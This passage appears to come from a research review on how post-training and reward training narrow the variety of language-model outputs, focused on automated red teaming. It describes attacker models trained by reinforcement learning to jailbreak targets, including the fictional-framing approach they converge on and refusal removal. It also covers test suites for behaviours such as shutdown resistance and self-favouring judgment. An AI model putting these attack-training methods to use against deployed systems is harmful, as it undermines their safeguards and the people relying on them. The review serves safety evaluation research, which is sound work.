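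To counter this loss of diversity, Springer and colleagues pretrained models to write a short description of a text's content before the text itself, then kept fine-tuning from directly changing how the models write those descriptions. With this method, a 2.5-billion-parameter model closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between an ordinary assistant and the base model. The method requires changes to pretraining, so it cannot help a team that has only a finished assistant.

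### Lost variety and lost errors

The main objection to all these comparisons is that base models also write more bad answers, which can raise a diversity score. Ten different wrong answers to an arithmetic problem would raise it, for example, but losing them does no harm. On open-ended chat requests, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that the Llama-3-8B base model was 3.15 times as diverse as its assistant version, but the assistant's answers scored 5.95 times as high for quality.

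Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of variety caused by removing mistakes from the loss among correct answers. They used tasks with checkable answers and measured variety among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones. On GSM8K, Think's mean distance was lower than the base model's by 0.121 among all answers (0.051 compared with 0.172) and by 0.085 among correct answers (0.050 compared with 0.135). On these averages, about 70% of the loss was reduced variety among correct answers, and the rest came from removing mistakes.

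The share of narrowing that is real depends on the task. Karouzos and colleagues put it at 83% for instructions with checkable format rules, 57% to 64% for mathematics, and, for two sets of programming problems, 38% on MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval. The exact percentages deserve some caution. The published averages for the finished Think model imply about 65% for MBPP, and its correct MBPP programs were also much more uniform in structure, with an average distance of 0.59 compared with 0.93 for the base model. The HumanEval estimate probably rests on few problems, since the base model solved only 14% of HumanEval problems within 16 attempts in the main accuracy test.

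The good result for RL-Zero also looks weaker when only correct answers are counted. One RL-Zero model, trained for longer on code, had a first-attempt accuracy of 66.5% on HumanEval, compared with 1.6% for the base model. Its HumanEval outputs were slightly more varied overall than the base model's, but its correct programs were less varied than Instruct's. A high overall variety score can therefore hide a loss of variety on the task a model has learned.

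Repeated attempts matter in red teaming, so the next table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Task | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 50.0 → 75.6 | 76.8 → 78.8 | 70.8 → 81.2 |
| MBPP | 23.9 → 54.0 | 44.1 → 58.0 | 37.8 → 53.2 |
| Common misconceptions | 10.0 → 28.5 | 8.6 → 19.3 | 8.1 → 19.6 |

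The base model gains far more from extra attempts than the assistants do. On MBPP, it starts 14 points behind Instruct and finishes level. On questions about common misconceptions, it eventually finds correct answers to nearly 50% more questions than either assistant, probably because the assistants keep repeating the same misconception. But in algebra, both assistants are still ahead after 16 attempts. Lower variety therefore doesn't always mean that a model solves fewer problems, at least within a small number of attempts.

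### Diversity among usable outputs

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) include quality in their measure of diversity. They define effective semantic diversity as the number of different valid outputs divided by the total number of outputs. Their main test used 108 programming prompts that specified the form of the input but left the program's purpose open. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if they returned the same result for every test input.

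Suppose a base model and an assistant each write 32 programs, and the score is the number of different things the working programs do, divided by 32. Six of the base model's programs work, and each does something different, so it scores 6/32, or 0.19. The assistant's 28 working programs do ten different things, so it scores 10/32, or 0.31. The assistant scores higher even though many of its working programs do the same thing as another and none of the base model's do.

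Shypula and colleagues found a similar pattern in models built on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Models trained with preference optimization or reinforcement learning scored 1.29 standard deviations higher than base models on effective diversity, but 2.29 lower on a measure based on embeddings alone. They also scored 0.77 higher on effective diversity than models that had only had supervised fine-tuning, but 1.31 lower when the researchers counted only valid programs. Their advantage came from writing more programs that worked, which outweighed the extra repetition.

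The result for code has a further weakness. For these comparisons, Shypula and colleagues averaged the diversity score over pairs of programs and counted a working program and a broken one as fully different. If 16 of 32 programs fail and the other 16 all do the same thing, the pairwise score is 0.52, although the set contains one idea. The simple count gives 0.03. A model could therefore raise its pairwise score just by making more of its programs work. On stories, where the score gives little credit to a pair that includes a bad story, preference-tuned models again beat base models, by 1.53 standard deviations. The pairwise rule is therefore unlikely to explain the overall finding, although the story score also rises when quality improves and variety does not.

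For red teaming, the right measure of diversity is variety among usable outputs, because incoherent prompts are useless but odd ones may expose unexpected faults. But red teams need their own definition of "usable". A judge that rewards helpful or well-written text could reject strange requests that a real user or attacker might send. A better test would be whether the target could plausibly receive the prompt and whether the prompt tests for something that would count as a failure.

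The choice of measure also depends on how much work it takes to check an output. Dividing by all outputs suits research ideas, because every bad one takes a lot of work to check. If a program can discard broken attacks with very little computation, the number of distinct usable attacks within the budget is a better guide. In the example with 32 programs, suppose the assistant can produce only those ten programs, while the base model's working programs keep differing. The base model would then match the assistant's count of distinct working programs after about 53 attempts and exceed it after that.

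### Default answers and steerability

In the studies so far, the models mostly chose what to write about. A tester can also request a particular kind of attack, and a narrow range of default answers matters less if the model can give other answers when asked. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses "default collapse" for the concentration of ordinary answers on one perspective, and "steerability" for the ability to adopt another perspective on instruction.

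One study trained its own series of checkpoints on questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable options, one for each side of a cultural value such as individualism or collectivism, and training always favoured the same side. After three passes of supervised fine-tuning over a few hundred questions at most, Llama-3.1 chose the trained side by default on all the new questions. The share of questions on which it could follow instructions to take either side fell from 88% to 0.9%.

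Refusal explained only a small part of this. The model had largely stopped telling the options apart. When Dierking and colleagues asked it which option matched a described perspective, it identified both sides correctly on 11% of questions, down from 76%. Further training on this identification task alone raised both identification and steering above 90% and left the default mostly unchanged. Some of the recovery may reflect practice with the prompt format, since the identification prompts closely resembled the steering prompts.

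The loss was much smaller when the model wrote in its own words. A judge rated how well its answers followed an instruction to take the untrained side, on a scale where 7 is full compliance and 4 is neutral. The average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the model still tended to favor the side it was told to take. This smaller loss is more relevant here because attacks and hypotheses are free text. The training was deliberately one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues say that it does not represent deployed models. Their experiment shows that post-training can damage a model's ability to produce alternatives on request, but it does not measure how much of that ability current assistants have lost.

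### Distance from attack writing

None of these studies tested models on writing attacks or generating research hypotheses. There is some reason to expect the narrowing to carry over to these tasks, because Karouzos and colleagues found that a model with low variety on one task tended to have low variety on the others. But Think retained between 20% and 62% of the base model's variety depending on the task, so its average of 38% is a poor predictor for a new task. Tests on summaries and mathematics problems also cannot show the effects of refusals and safety training.

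The models were also far smaller than the strongest current systems, whose developers do not generally release the base versions. If the trend Springer and colleagues observed continues at larger sizes, results from 7-billion-parameter models would understate the gap. However, their largest assistant had 72 billion parameters, and developers have since changed their post-training methods considerably.

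## Comparing models as writers of attacks and test cases

Researchers could measure how many failures a red team misses because of inherited narrowing by giving a base model and its post-trained version the same attack-writing task and counting the distinct failures each one exposes. No published study appears to have done this, and it is the largest gap in the evidence. Researchers have instead compared different assistants as writers of attacks and tests. The assistants differ greatly in what they find, but they also differ in developer, size and training data, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of post-training.

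### Near misses

Some studies come close to the missing comparison. *ASTPrompter* (2024) included an untuned base model among its baseline attackers, but not that model's assistant version. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues varied how the attacker learned to attack. Tava and *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) each compared an assistant with the same assistant after attack training, so both concern narrowing acquired during that training. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) tested models as attackers with and without their safety training, but compared them by success rate. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* also measured success, across more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, and found that more capable attackers succeed more often.

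Anyone running the missing experiment will have to deal with refusals from both models. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) put 200 harmful requests directly to three base models. The Qwen model refused 97.5% of them, the Llama model 47.5% and the Ministral model 29.5%, and later training raised the rate for all three. Modern base models may learn to refuse during pretraining, when developers filter the text or add examples of safe conduct.

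Refusing a harmful request is slightly different from refusing to write a test prompt, and a base model might readily continue a list of sample attacks. A fair comparison would probably give the base and aligned models the same list, discard refusals, and count distinct failures after the same number of attempts.

### Usable attacks from three assistants

Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) came closer to a direct comparison of attackers in *AutoRed* by swapping the attack model in their red-teaming system. The attack model writes prompts from the viewpoints of many fictional people. A verifier model then estimates how many of six target models would give a harmful answer to each prompt, and the system keeps prompts with an estimate of 5 or 6.

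| Attack model | Usable prompts from a set of 50,000 | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 4,512 | 9.0% |
| Mistral-Large | 1,944 | 3.9% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0 | 0% |

These figures measure yield, not variety. The 1,944 prompts could be more varied than the 4,512, which might be variations on a few ideas. Diao and colleagues measured variety only to compare their method with others. AutoRed's two published sets of prompts scored 0.80 and 0.83 on average embedding distance, while sets from five other methods scored between 0.29 and 0.67. The same calculation on the prompts from the two Mistral models would have shown which model wrote the more varied set.

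Diao and colleagues think Llama3-8B-Instruct failed because of its stronger safety training. That is plausible, but the zero could come from refusals or from prompts that the verifier judged too weak. The later Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused only about a quarter of the time as the attacker in *Chasing Moving Targets*, so refusal may not be the whole explanation. Llama and Mistral models also differ in their pretraining data and the rest of their post-training, and either difference could have contributed.

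The counts have other weaknesses. In a test with a looser threshold, only 68% of the prompts that the verifier marked as effective were effective. The counts also probably include rewritten prompts. In a separate run, only 373 of 100,000 newly written prompts scored 5 or 6, a far lower yield than either Mistral model has in the table. But three rounds of rewriting prompts that had scored 0 produced 1,842 usable prompts from Mistral-Large and 4,299 from the smaller model, close to the totals in the table. If the counts do include rewritten prompts, the comparison mostly reflects how well each model repairs failed prompts and is a poor measure of the range of ideas it starts with.

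### Topics that models choose unprompted

*HarmProfile* (2026) examines range more directly by comparing the harmful topics that 23 models produce when given no topic. New topics eventually stopped appearing. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced valid material on all 100 topics that the researchers named, so the plateau came from the model's default choices, not from a lack of knowledge. This resembles the "default collapse" that Dierking and colleagues describe.

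A red team can get past such a plateau by supplying the topics itself, but then it covers only the topics someone listed. Among Qwen 3.5 models with 4 billion to 122 billion parameters, those with more total parameters seemed to cover a broader range of topics. But Springer and colleagues found that larger assistants generally wrote less varied stories, so the effect of size may depend on the task.

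### Test suites written by Bloom

Developers also use models to write whole evaluations. Bloom, an open-source tool that Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, released through Anthropic, takes a researcher's description of a behaviour, such as flattery or resistance to being shut down, and builds a test suite in four stages:

1. **Understanding:** a model reads the description and any sample transcripts, and works out what the suite should measure.
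2. **Ideation:** a model writes the scenarios, including the situation, the simulated user and the instructions that the target will receive.
3. **Rollout:** a model plays the user and any tools in a conversation with the target.
4. **Judgment:** a model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. The main result is usually the share of conversations that score at least 7.

A diversity setting determines how many separate scenarios the model invents at the ideation stage. At 0.2, the model invents ten scenarios for a suite of 50 tests, then writes four variations of each.

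Fifty tests of this kind carry less information than 50 unrelated ones. The usual formula for clustered samples gives an effective number of 50/(1 + 4ρ), where ρ is the correlation between results from the same original scenario. The suite is equivalent to about 17 independent tests if ρ is 0.5, and to ten if variants of the same scenario always give the same result.

To check the setting, Gupta and colleagues generated suites at six values and asked another model, which did not know the values, to rate each suite's diversity. The ratings rose with the setting, which confirms that it reduces obvious repetition. But even at the highest setting, the ideation model limits how different the scenarios are, and the ratings do not measure how many of the situations that trigger a behaviour are in the suite.

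### How the choice of model changes the tests

Gupta and colleagues also tested how much the suite depends on the model that writes it. They had Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 each write 100 questions to test for political bias, and repeated every experiment three times. Another model then classified the questions. All four covered topics fairly evenly, but they differed in other ways:

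- Claude and Grok mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi mostly asked about policy.
- Grok wrote far more questions with a strong Democratic slant than the other models.
- Kimi wrote many more with a strong conservative slant.
- GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral questions.

Adding two sample questions to the ideation stage, one from each side of politics, made Claude's questions more charged in both directions. Giving Claude web access at this stage, with a suggestion to look at the two main US parties' websites, made the questions neutral and heavily focused on policy.

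The findings on reasoning effort are less clear. The main text of *Bloom* states that the ideation model's reasoning effort has no meaningful effect on the mix of scenarios, but the appendix reports that turning off extended reasoning produced an almost perfect political balance. These statements can both be true only if the main text refers to the difference between medium and high effort.

According to the appendix, the quality ratings, which appear to include a score for the suite's overall diversity, changed little between these set-ups. A developer who looked only at that score could therefore miss a large shift in political slant. None of the set-ups produced many questions about culture, one of the three question types in the classification. Combining questions from several models could have evened out the slant, but few of the questions would still have been about culture.

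The mix of questions can decide which of two models looks safer. Suppose model A gives biased answers to 30% of politically charged questions and to no neutral ones, while model B gives biased answers to 10% of both. In a test suite where 10% of the questions are charged, A's overall rate is 3% and B's is 10%. If half the questions are charged, A's rate rises to 15% and B's stays at 10%, so B now looks safer.

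Rankings also shifted in Bloom's tests of whether Claude models favour themselves when they are supposed to judge neutrally. Gupta and colleagues measured how stable the rankings were with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every configuration ranks the models identically and 0 when the rankings show no agreement. It was 0.66 when they varied the number of sample transcripts, 0.63 when they varied conversation length, and 0.38 when they varied the reasoning effort of the models that ran the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest bias in nearly every configuration, so its first place was more reliable than the order of the other models.

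A further experiment kept the scenarios fixed and changed only the model that ran the conversations. The researchers had instructed the target to become steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, so they knew the behaviour was there. The target scored only about one point higher than a normal model when GPT-5 ran the conversations, compared with about six points higher when the other models did. A developer who relied on GPT-5 could easily have concluded that the target behaved normally. The weakness was in how GPT-5 carried out the tests, so a wider range of scenarios would not necessarily have helped.

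To compare targets fairly, developers should at least use the same model to write and run every test, as Gupta and colleagues did when they compared 16 models. This makes scores comparable, but the tests still reflect that model's blind spots, so developers should repeat important comparisons with a different model writing the tests.

### Counting the bugs that tests catch

Software testing allows a more direct measure of what narrow tests miss, because researchers can collect programs that they already know are wrong. Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, introduced a benchmark called TestCase-Eval with 500 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and 200 wrong human solutions to each. A model reads only the problem and writes N test inputs. The score is

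Cov@N = |F(t₁) ∪ F(t₂) ∪ … ∪ F(t_N)| / |F_total|

where F(tᵢ) is the set of wrong solutions that test i catches and F_total is the set of all the wrong solutions. The union counts each solution once. If two tests each catch 40 of 100 wrong solutions, Cov@2 is 80% when the two groups don't overlap and 40% when they are identical.

| Test writer | 1 test | 5 tests | 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56.2% | 85.7% | 97.2% |
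| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 82.3% | 95.7% |
| Codestral-22B | 34.8% | 68.8% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 44.4% | 70.9% | 88.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31.9% | 65.3% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.3% | 67.5% | 80.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 37.3% | 58.9% | 78.3% |

With a single test, GPT-4.1 caught 10.5 percentage points more of the wrong solutions than Codestral. With 20 tests, it caught 10.8 points fewer, probably because its later tests more often caught solutions its earlier ones had already caught.

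Two of the reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, were further trained from Qwen2.5-32B, so they offer the closest comparison here of different post-training on one base. With 20 tests, both caught fewer wrong solutions than the model listed as Qwen2.5-32B, presumably its standard assistant version. In a second task, where the models saw one wrong program and had to write a single input to expose its fault, the two reasoning models did better, scoring 41.6% and 40.2% compared with 32.3%. Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are better at both tasks. That holds for Qwen3-32B but not for these two, whose training may have made them better at exposing faults in a program they are shown while narrowing the range of tests they write by default. The evidence for this is weak because coverage scores varied noticeably between runs.

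The human figures come from two experts working on 20 of the problems, so the 1.5-point gap between them and Qwen3-32B at 20 tests may not be meaningful. The experts' lead was far larger on the second task, 93.3% against 43.8% for the best model. Cov@N counts wrong programs rather than kinds of mistake, so if 150 of 200 wrong programs contain the same error, one test that exposes it scores 75%.

The models in the table are old. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) reports newer scores for 63 faulty solutions, but the scores are not directly comparable with the table's because the problems differ. A coding agent caught 22.3% of the faulty solutions with one test, 85.3% with 20 and 95.2% with 60. A random generator that uses little compute caught 17.5% with one test, more than the 12.3% caught by a method in the style of EvalPlus, an established test generator. But with 20 tests the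 random generator caught only 37.7%, compared with 62.5% for the EvalPlus-style method. This fits Hong and colleagues' objection to relying on randomness for variety.

### User stories by students and by models

Software requirements are another kind of list in which a missing item can be expensive. Teams often write them as user stories, short statements of what a particular user wants a system to do and why. *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues, 2025) repeated an experiment in which 30 students interviewed a fictitious customer about software for a summer camp and then each wrote at least 50 stories. This time, 30 separate copies of each of ten language models did the interviewing, and another copy of the same model played the customer.

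Quattrocchi and colleagues treated two stories as equivalent if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was at least 0.8. They measured diversity as the percentage of stories in one list with no equivalent in another, averaged over all pairs of writers. Students scored 98.58%, while the models ranged from 44.23% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 74.74% for Grok Beta. On average, more than half the stories in one Claude 3 Sonnet list had an equivalent in another of its lists.

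But the models covered more of the customer's 53 reference stories than the students did. The students' 1,530 stories together matched 28 of them, while the models each matched between 31 and 51. Claude 3 Sonnet, the least diverse model, tied for the highest coverage, while the small Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest coverage and nearly the highest diversity.

These results do not show that low diversity is harmless. The model playing the customer had the reference stories in its context, so it could pass their wording on to the interviewer almost unchanged. Quattrocchi and colleagues also point out that the list contains mainly standard requirements, which favours models that propose obvious requirements. Catalogues of attack techniques favour such models for the same reason.

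The students' score is also suspiciously high. If it were accurate, two people who had interviewed the same customer about the same software would have shared, on average, less than one requirement out of about 50. The similarity threshold probably missed some matches, because people phrase the same request in many ways. When human annotators checked pairs with similarities between 0.6 and 0.8, they judged 5 out of 80 to have the same meaning. Each story has about 50 chances to match something in another list, so even a small error rate could mean that many shared requirements were missed.

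*DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) measured the variety of algorithms in solutions to programming problems and also found less diversity in models' work than in people's. Across 24 models, the solutions had about 31% of the diversity of human ones by default, and about 70% with the best method for increasing it. The result suggests that models use a narrow range of approaches, but because the study examined solutions rather than tests, it doesn't show how many faults the models would miss.

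### More varied inputs and code coverage

Luan, Wei and colleagues (2025) changed the variety of a model's output while keeping the model the same, which none of the comparisons above did. In *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation*, they asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small assistant, for email addresses and web colour codes, and blocked any word fragment that would break the format's rules.

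Software enforces such rules by representing the format as an automaton, a network of states in which each character moves the text from one state to the next. An email address, for example, reaches a new state when the @ sign appears. The share of states that a set of outputs visits shows how much of the format they use. After generating 1,000 email addresses, the model had visited only 18.6% of the states. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased this to just 23.3%, and the model still never produced some valid forms, such as an address with a quoted name before the @ sign.

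Luan and colleagues then kept a running count of how often the outputs had moved between each pair of states, and raised the probability of word fragments that would lead along rarely used paths. They used a second count to reduce this bonus for fragments that would keep returning to the same states within one output, because otherwise the model got stuck in loops. State coverage rose to 95.4% for email addresses and from 17.0% to 62.5% for colours. Generation was 2% slower for addresses and 8% slower for colours.

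They fed both sets of outputs into two Python libraries that process such text and measured branch coverage, the share of a program's possible decision outcomes that the tests trigger. Steering raised coverage from 46.19% to 59.08% in email_validator and from 78.04% to 83.18% in webcolors, with the same model and number of samples in both conditions. This is fairly direct evidence that a model's default outputs can miss parts of a program that the same model can reach when steered.

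The experiment does not show how many bugs the extra coverage would reveal, since a test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault. Nearly all the inputs were valid by design, so much of the code for handling invalid input went untested. The method also needs a format with exact rules, which attacks written in ordinary language don't have. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) instead uses diversity to guide the search for tests of applications that accept ordinary language.

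The email result also shows that general measures of variety may not track branch coverage. The Vendi score of the addresses barely changed, from 702.1 to 707.7, while branch coverage rose by almost 13 points. For colours, the score rose from 98.0 to 169.9, but branch coverage rose by only about 5 points. The Vendi score here was based on the characters that outputs shared, and two addresses with entirely different names can still follow the same path through the program.

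## What reward training does to an attacker model

Many red teams train the attacker on its own successes. Researchers can then compare the attacker before and after training, which avoids the differences in developer, size and pretraining data that complicate comparisons between assistants. In most of these experiments, the attacks became more successful and more alike.

### Four kinds of attacker in 2022

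In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez and colleagues looked for questions that would make a chatbot give offensive replies. The attacker and the chatbot both ran on Gopher, a base model with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier scored the replies.

The simplest attacker generated half a million questions by continuing a list of questions to ask someone. For a few-shot attacker, each prompt also included five of these questions, with a preference for successful ones. The researchers made a supervised attacker by fine-tuning Gopher on the successful questions, then trained it further by reinforcement learning with three strengths of KL penalty. The table includes questions by paid human testers for comparison. A higher Self-BLEU score means less variety.

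| Attacker | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 3.7% | 0.42 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 0.44 | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 0.50 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strongest penalty | 13.9% | 0.52 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, middle penalty | 27.7% | 0.79 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weakest penalty | 42.3% | 0.84 | 23.3% |
| Human testers | 11.7% | 0.49 | 69.1% |

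Success rose and variety fell at every step. Between plain sampling and the strongest penalty, success nearly quadrupled while variety fell only modestly. Weakening the penalty then tripled success but removed most of the remaining variety. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of the most successful attacker's questions, and nearly all of these were presumably versions of one question about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

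Gopher had not been through post-training, so earlier post-training could not have narrowed the range of this attacker's outputs. Reward training can therefore narrow an attacker's outputs on its own.

In the same work, Perez and colleagues used a smaller, 7-billion-parameter attacker and made the few-shot method increasingly favour successful examples. Offensive replies rose from 5.4% to 13.4% while Self-BLEU stayed at about 0.33, an apparent exception to the pattern. However, the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 6.8% to 36.1%. The attacker had moved towards provoking the chatbot with insults or crude questions, and the measures of wording did not reflect this change.

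### The group-relative advantage

More recent attackers often learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The attacker writes a group of attacks with the same goal, and training compares each attack's reward r with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

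Suppose an attacker writes 16 attacks. Four succeed and earn a reward of 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one attack had succeeded, its advantage would have been 3.87. If all 16 had succeeded or all had failed, every advantage would have been zero, and the attacker would have learned nothing from the group.

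Suppose ten of the 16 attacks use approach A, with three successes, and six use approach B, with one success. The advantages for A add up to about +1.15 and those for B to about −1.15. B succeeds one time in six, below the group average of one in four, so training tends to discourage it even though it sometimes works.

### Stronger attackers from AdvGRPO

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this method in a system called AdvGRPO. They trained Qwen models to attack GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model that also acted as the judge during training. One reward depended on how relevant, harmful and detailed the target's answer was. Another depended on whether the attack kept to its goal, followed a strategy from the attacker's instructions, and made sense.

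Training raised Qwen2.5-14B's success rate on unseen goals from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. The rate rose from 23.3% to 79.1% with a single message, and from 59.1% to 90.0% in conversations of up to five turns.

Other training that removed Qwen2.5-14B's refusals of harmful requests did not make it a better attacker. That version succeeded in 22.5% of single-message tests and 52.5% of conversations, slightly less often than the unmodified model. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that removing refusals is necessary but not sufficient for a good attacker.

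The second half of that conclusion is well supported, at least for models of this size, but the first half depends on the model. *Chasing Moving Targets* found no refusals when Qwen models acted as attackers, so Qwen2.5-14B may have had few refusals to remove. Qwen3.5-9B, however, often reasoned its way to a refusal, and its success rate rose from 0% before attack training to 79.1% afterwards. All these comparisons measure success, so they don't show whether an uncensored model writes more varied attacks.

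### Two remedies that changed the words

Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that their attacker models converged on a narrow set of approaches and that token entropy fell during training. Token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability across possible next word fragments. They tried two ways to keep entropy from falling.

The first was an entropy bonus, which rewarded the attacker for uncertainty over the first five fragments of an attack, which usually determine its approach. The bonus applied only when entropy was low, and grew when the attacker was doing badly. It was hard to tune, since a maximum weight of 0.1 kept entropy moderate but 0.15 made the attacker write nonsense.

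The second, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), estimates whether each fragment's update would raise or lower entropy, then rescales the updates so the two effects cancel. It avoided nonsense but made only small corrections because the two effects were already nearly balanced.

To compare the results, the researchers trained three attackers for 200 steps and had each write eight attacks per goal.

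| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus increased variety slightly but lowered the success rate by about ten points, and OPEFO changed almost nothing. The researchers read the attacks and found that the attacker with no remedy and the one with OPEFO nearly always presented the harmful request as part of a work of fiction. The bonus added some professional settings, which the researchers considered superficial variations on the same approach. A red team with finer categories might count some of these as different approaches.

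The failure makes sense because token entropy measures variation in word choice. An attacker that picks evenly among four synonyms at ten places in a fixed template can write more than a million different texts that all express the same idea.

The table has no column for the attacker before training, so it does not show how much variety training removed. Rewarding the attacker for following a supplied strategy may also have narrowed its output. Training with several strategy instructions would have tested this, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not try it.

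### Three runs with a before-and-after measure

Tava aimed to reproduce the loss of variety and supplied the missing baseline. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and its instructions named no strategy, so it could choose its own. The defender was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft assistant. In each of 12 rounds, the attacker was updated twice, each time on 16 attacks for each of 96 goals. The only reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. The defender then learned to refuse some of the attacks that had worked.

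To track variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other goals after every update. Attack diversity retention (ADR) is

ADR = Σ d(trained) / Σ d(untrained)

where d is the mean pairwise embedding distance between valid attacks on one goal, and the sums run over the goals. In the first run, the average distance fell from 0.221 to 0.143 by the last update, which gives an ADR of about 0.64. Because the measure compares attacks on the same goal, an attacker cannot score well merely by being given a varied list of goals.

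The next table shows ADR at the scheduled checks, which used fresh attacks. The success rates are for the first attack on each goal against the original, untrained defender.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 8 updates | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 16 updates | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| ADR after 24 updates, similar lengths compared | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
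| Success rate, before → after | 4% → 85% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 77% |

All three attackers lost well over a third of their original spread while their success rates rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. The loss took time to appear, and in two runs spread first rose far above its starting level, to 1.41 after one update and 1.66 after two. A team that stopped early could have concluded that reward training makes attacks more varied.

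Some of the drop in diversity comes from the attacks getting longer. They grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, and longer attacks tended to have more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the drop was about a fifth smaller.

The close agreement between the three final scores shows less than it appears to. All the runs used the same 26 goals, and Tava ended them early after seeing that variety had fallen below a target in every run. Scores also fluctuated between updates, with the first run recovering from 0.66 to 0.83 before falling again. The overall decline is clear, but these runs don't establish 0.62 as a constant that other attackers will approach.

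The ADR also leaves out any diversity lost before the experiment began. If post-training had already removed half of the base model's diversity, an ADR of 0.62 would mean the attacker kept 31% of the base model's diversity.

### Six possible causes

The first study showed that variety fell but not why. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) examined six possible causes in three new runs of 24 updates each. One run repeated the original set-up, one kept the defender fixed, and one halved the attacker's learning rate, which controls the size of its updates. Tava also reanalysed records from the three earlier runs.

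| Possible cause | Test | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The defender learns to block most attacks, so few kinds still work | Keep the defender fixed | The attacks narrowed sooner |
| Some attacks simply work better than others | Compare attacks that resemble earlier successes with the rest | They succeeded 10 to 15 points more often |
| The reward makes successful attacks more common | Compare successful attacks with all attacks | Successful attacks were more alike |
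| The random choice of at most 512 attacks per update distorts the mix | Compare chosen attacks with those available | Almost no difference |
| A few very large updates trap the attacker | Halve the learning rate | Narrowing was slower but still occurred |
| Longer attacks only look more alike | Compare attacks of similar length | Length explained part of the fall |

Tava favours a combination of the second and third causes, in which some attacks work better than others and the reward then makes the attacker repeat them. Several findings support this explanation.

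In the new runs, the mean distance between successful attacks was 70% to 93% of the mean distance between all attacks on the same goals. Successful attacks were also closer together in all 72 updates of the earlier runs. Their smaller number does not explain this, because a random subset has the same mean distance on average as the full set. The successful attacks were already clustered at the first update, when the untrained model had written all the attacks.

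For each new attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same goal from the previous update. During the first 12 updates, the new attack was about 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to work if the earlier one had worked. The gap was nearly the same in all three runs, including the one with a fixed defender. An attacker that favours attacks likely to work would therefore tend to produce attacks similar to its earlier successes.

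Convergence was clearest in the opening words. In the run that repeated the original set-up, the most common four-word opening appeared in at most 16% of attacks between updates 7 and 11, but in 83% to 88% over the last four updates. During the last six updates, attacks with that opening succeeded 62% of the time and other attacks 52%. As in the example with approaches A and B, the attacker had largely stopped using alternatives that still worked about half the time, because they worked less often than the most common opening.

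A measure of wording would not have detected this. Two attacks on the same goal shared few three-word sequences even before training, so the overlap barely changed in any of the new training runs. In the 2022 experiments, however, similar measures were enough to detect an attacker that kept asking about invisibility.

The explanation is incomplete because Tava did not measure whether each update made the successful attacks more likely. If it did, attack families that were overrepresented among the successes should have grown at the next update. The correlation between overrepresentation and growth was close to zero in the three earlier runs (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01) but between 0.30 and 0.65 in the new ones. A better test would change only the reward.

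The source of the advantage is also uncertain. A single classifier judged success, with no human check. If it tends to count harmless answers to fictional requests as harmful, the attacker may have learned to exploit that error. All the distances come from one encoder. Re-evaluating the existing attacks with a second classifier and a second encoder could test for both problems without new training.

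### Whether a learning defender keeps attacks varied

In principle, a defender that keeps learning should force the attacker to look for new methods. The follow-up's results at first seem to strongly confirm this.

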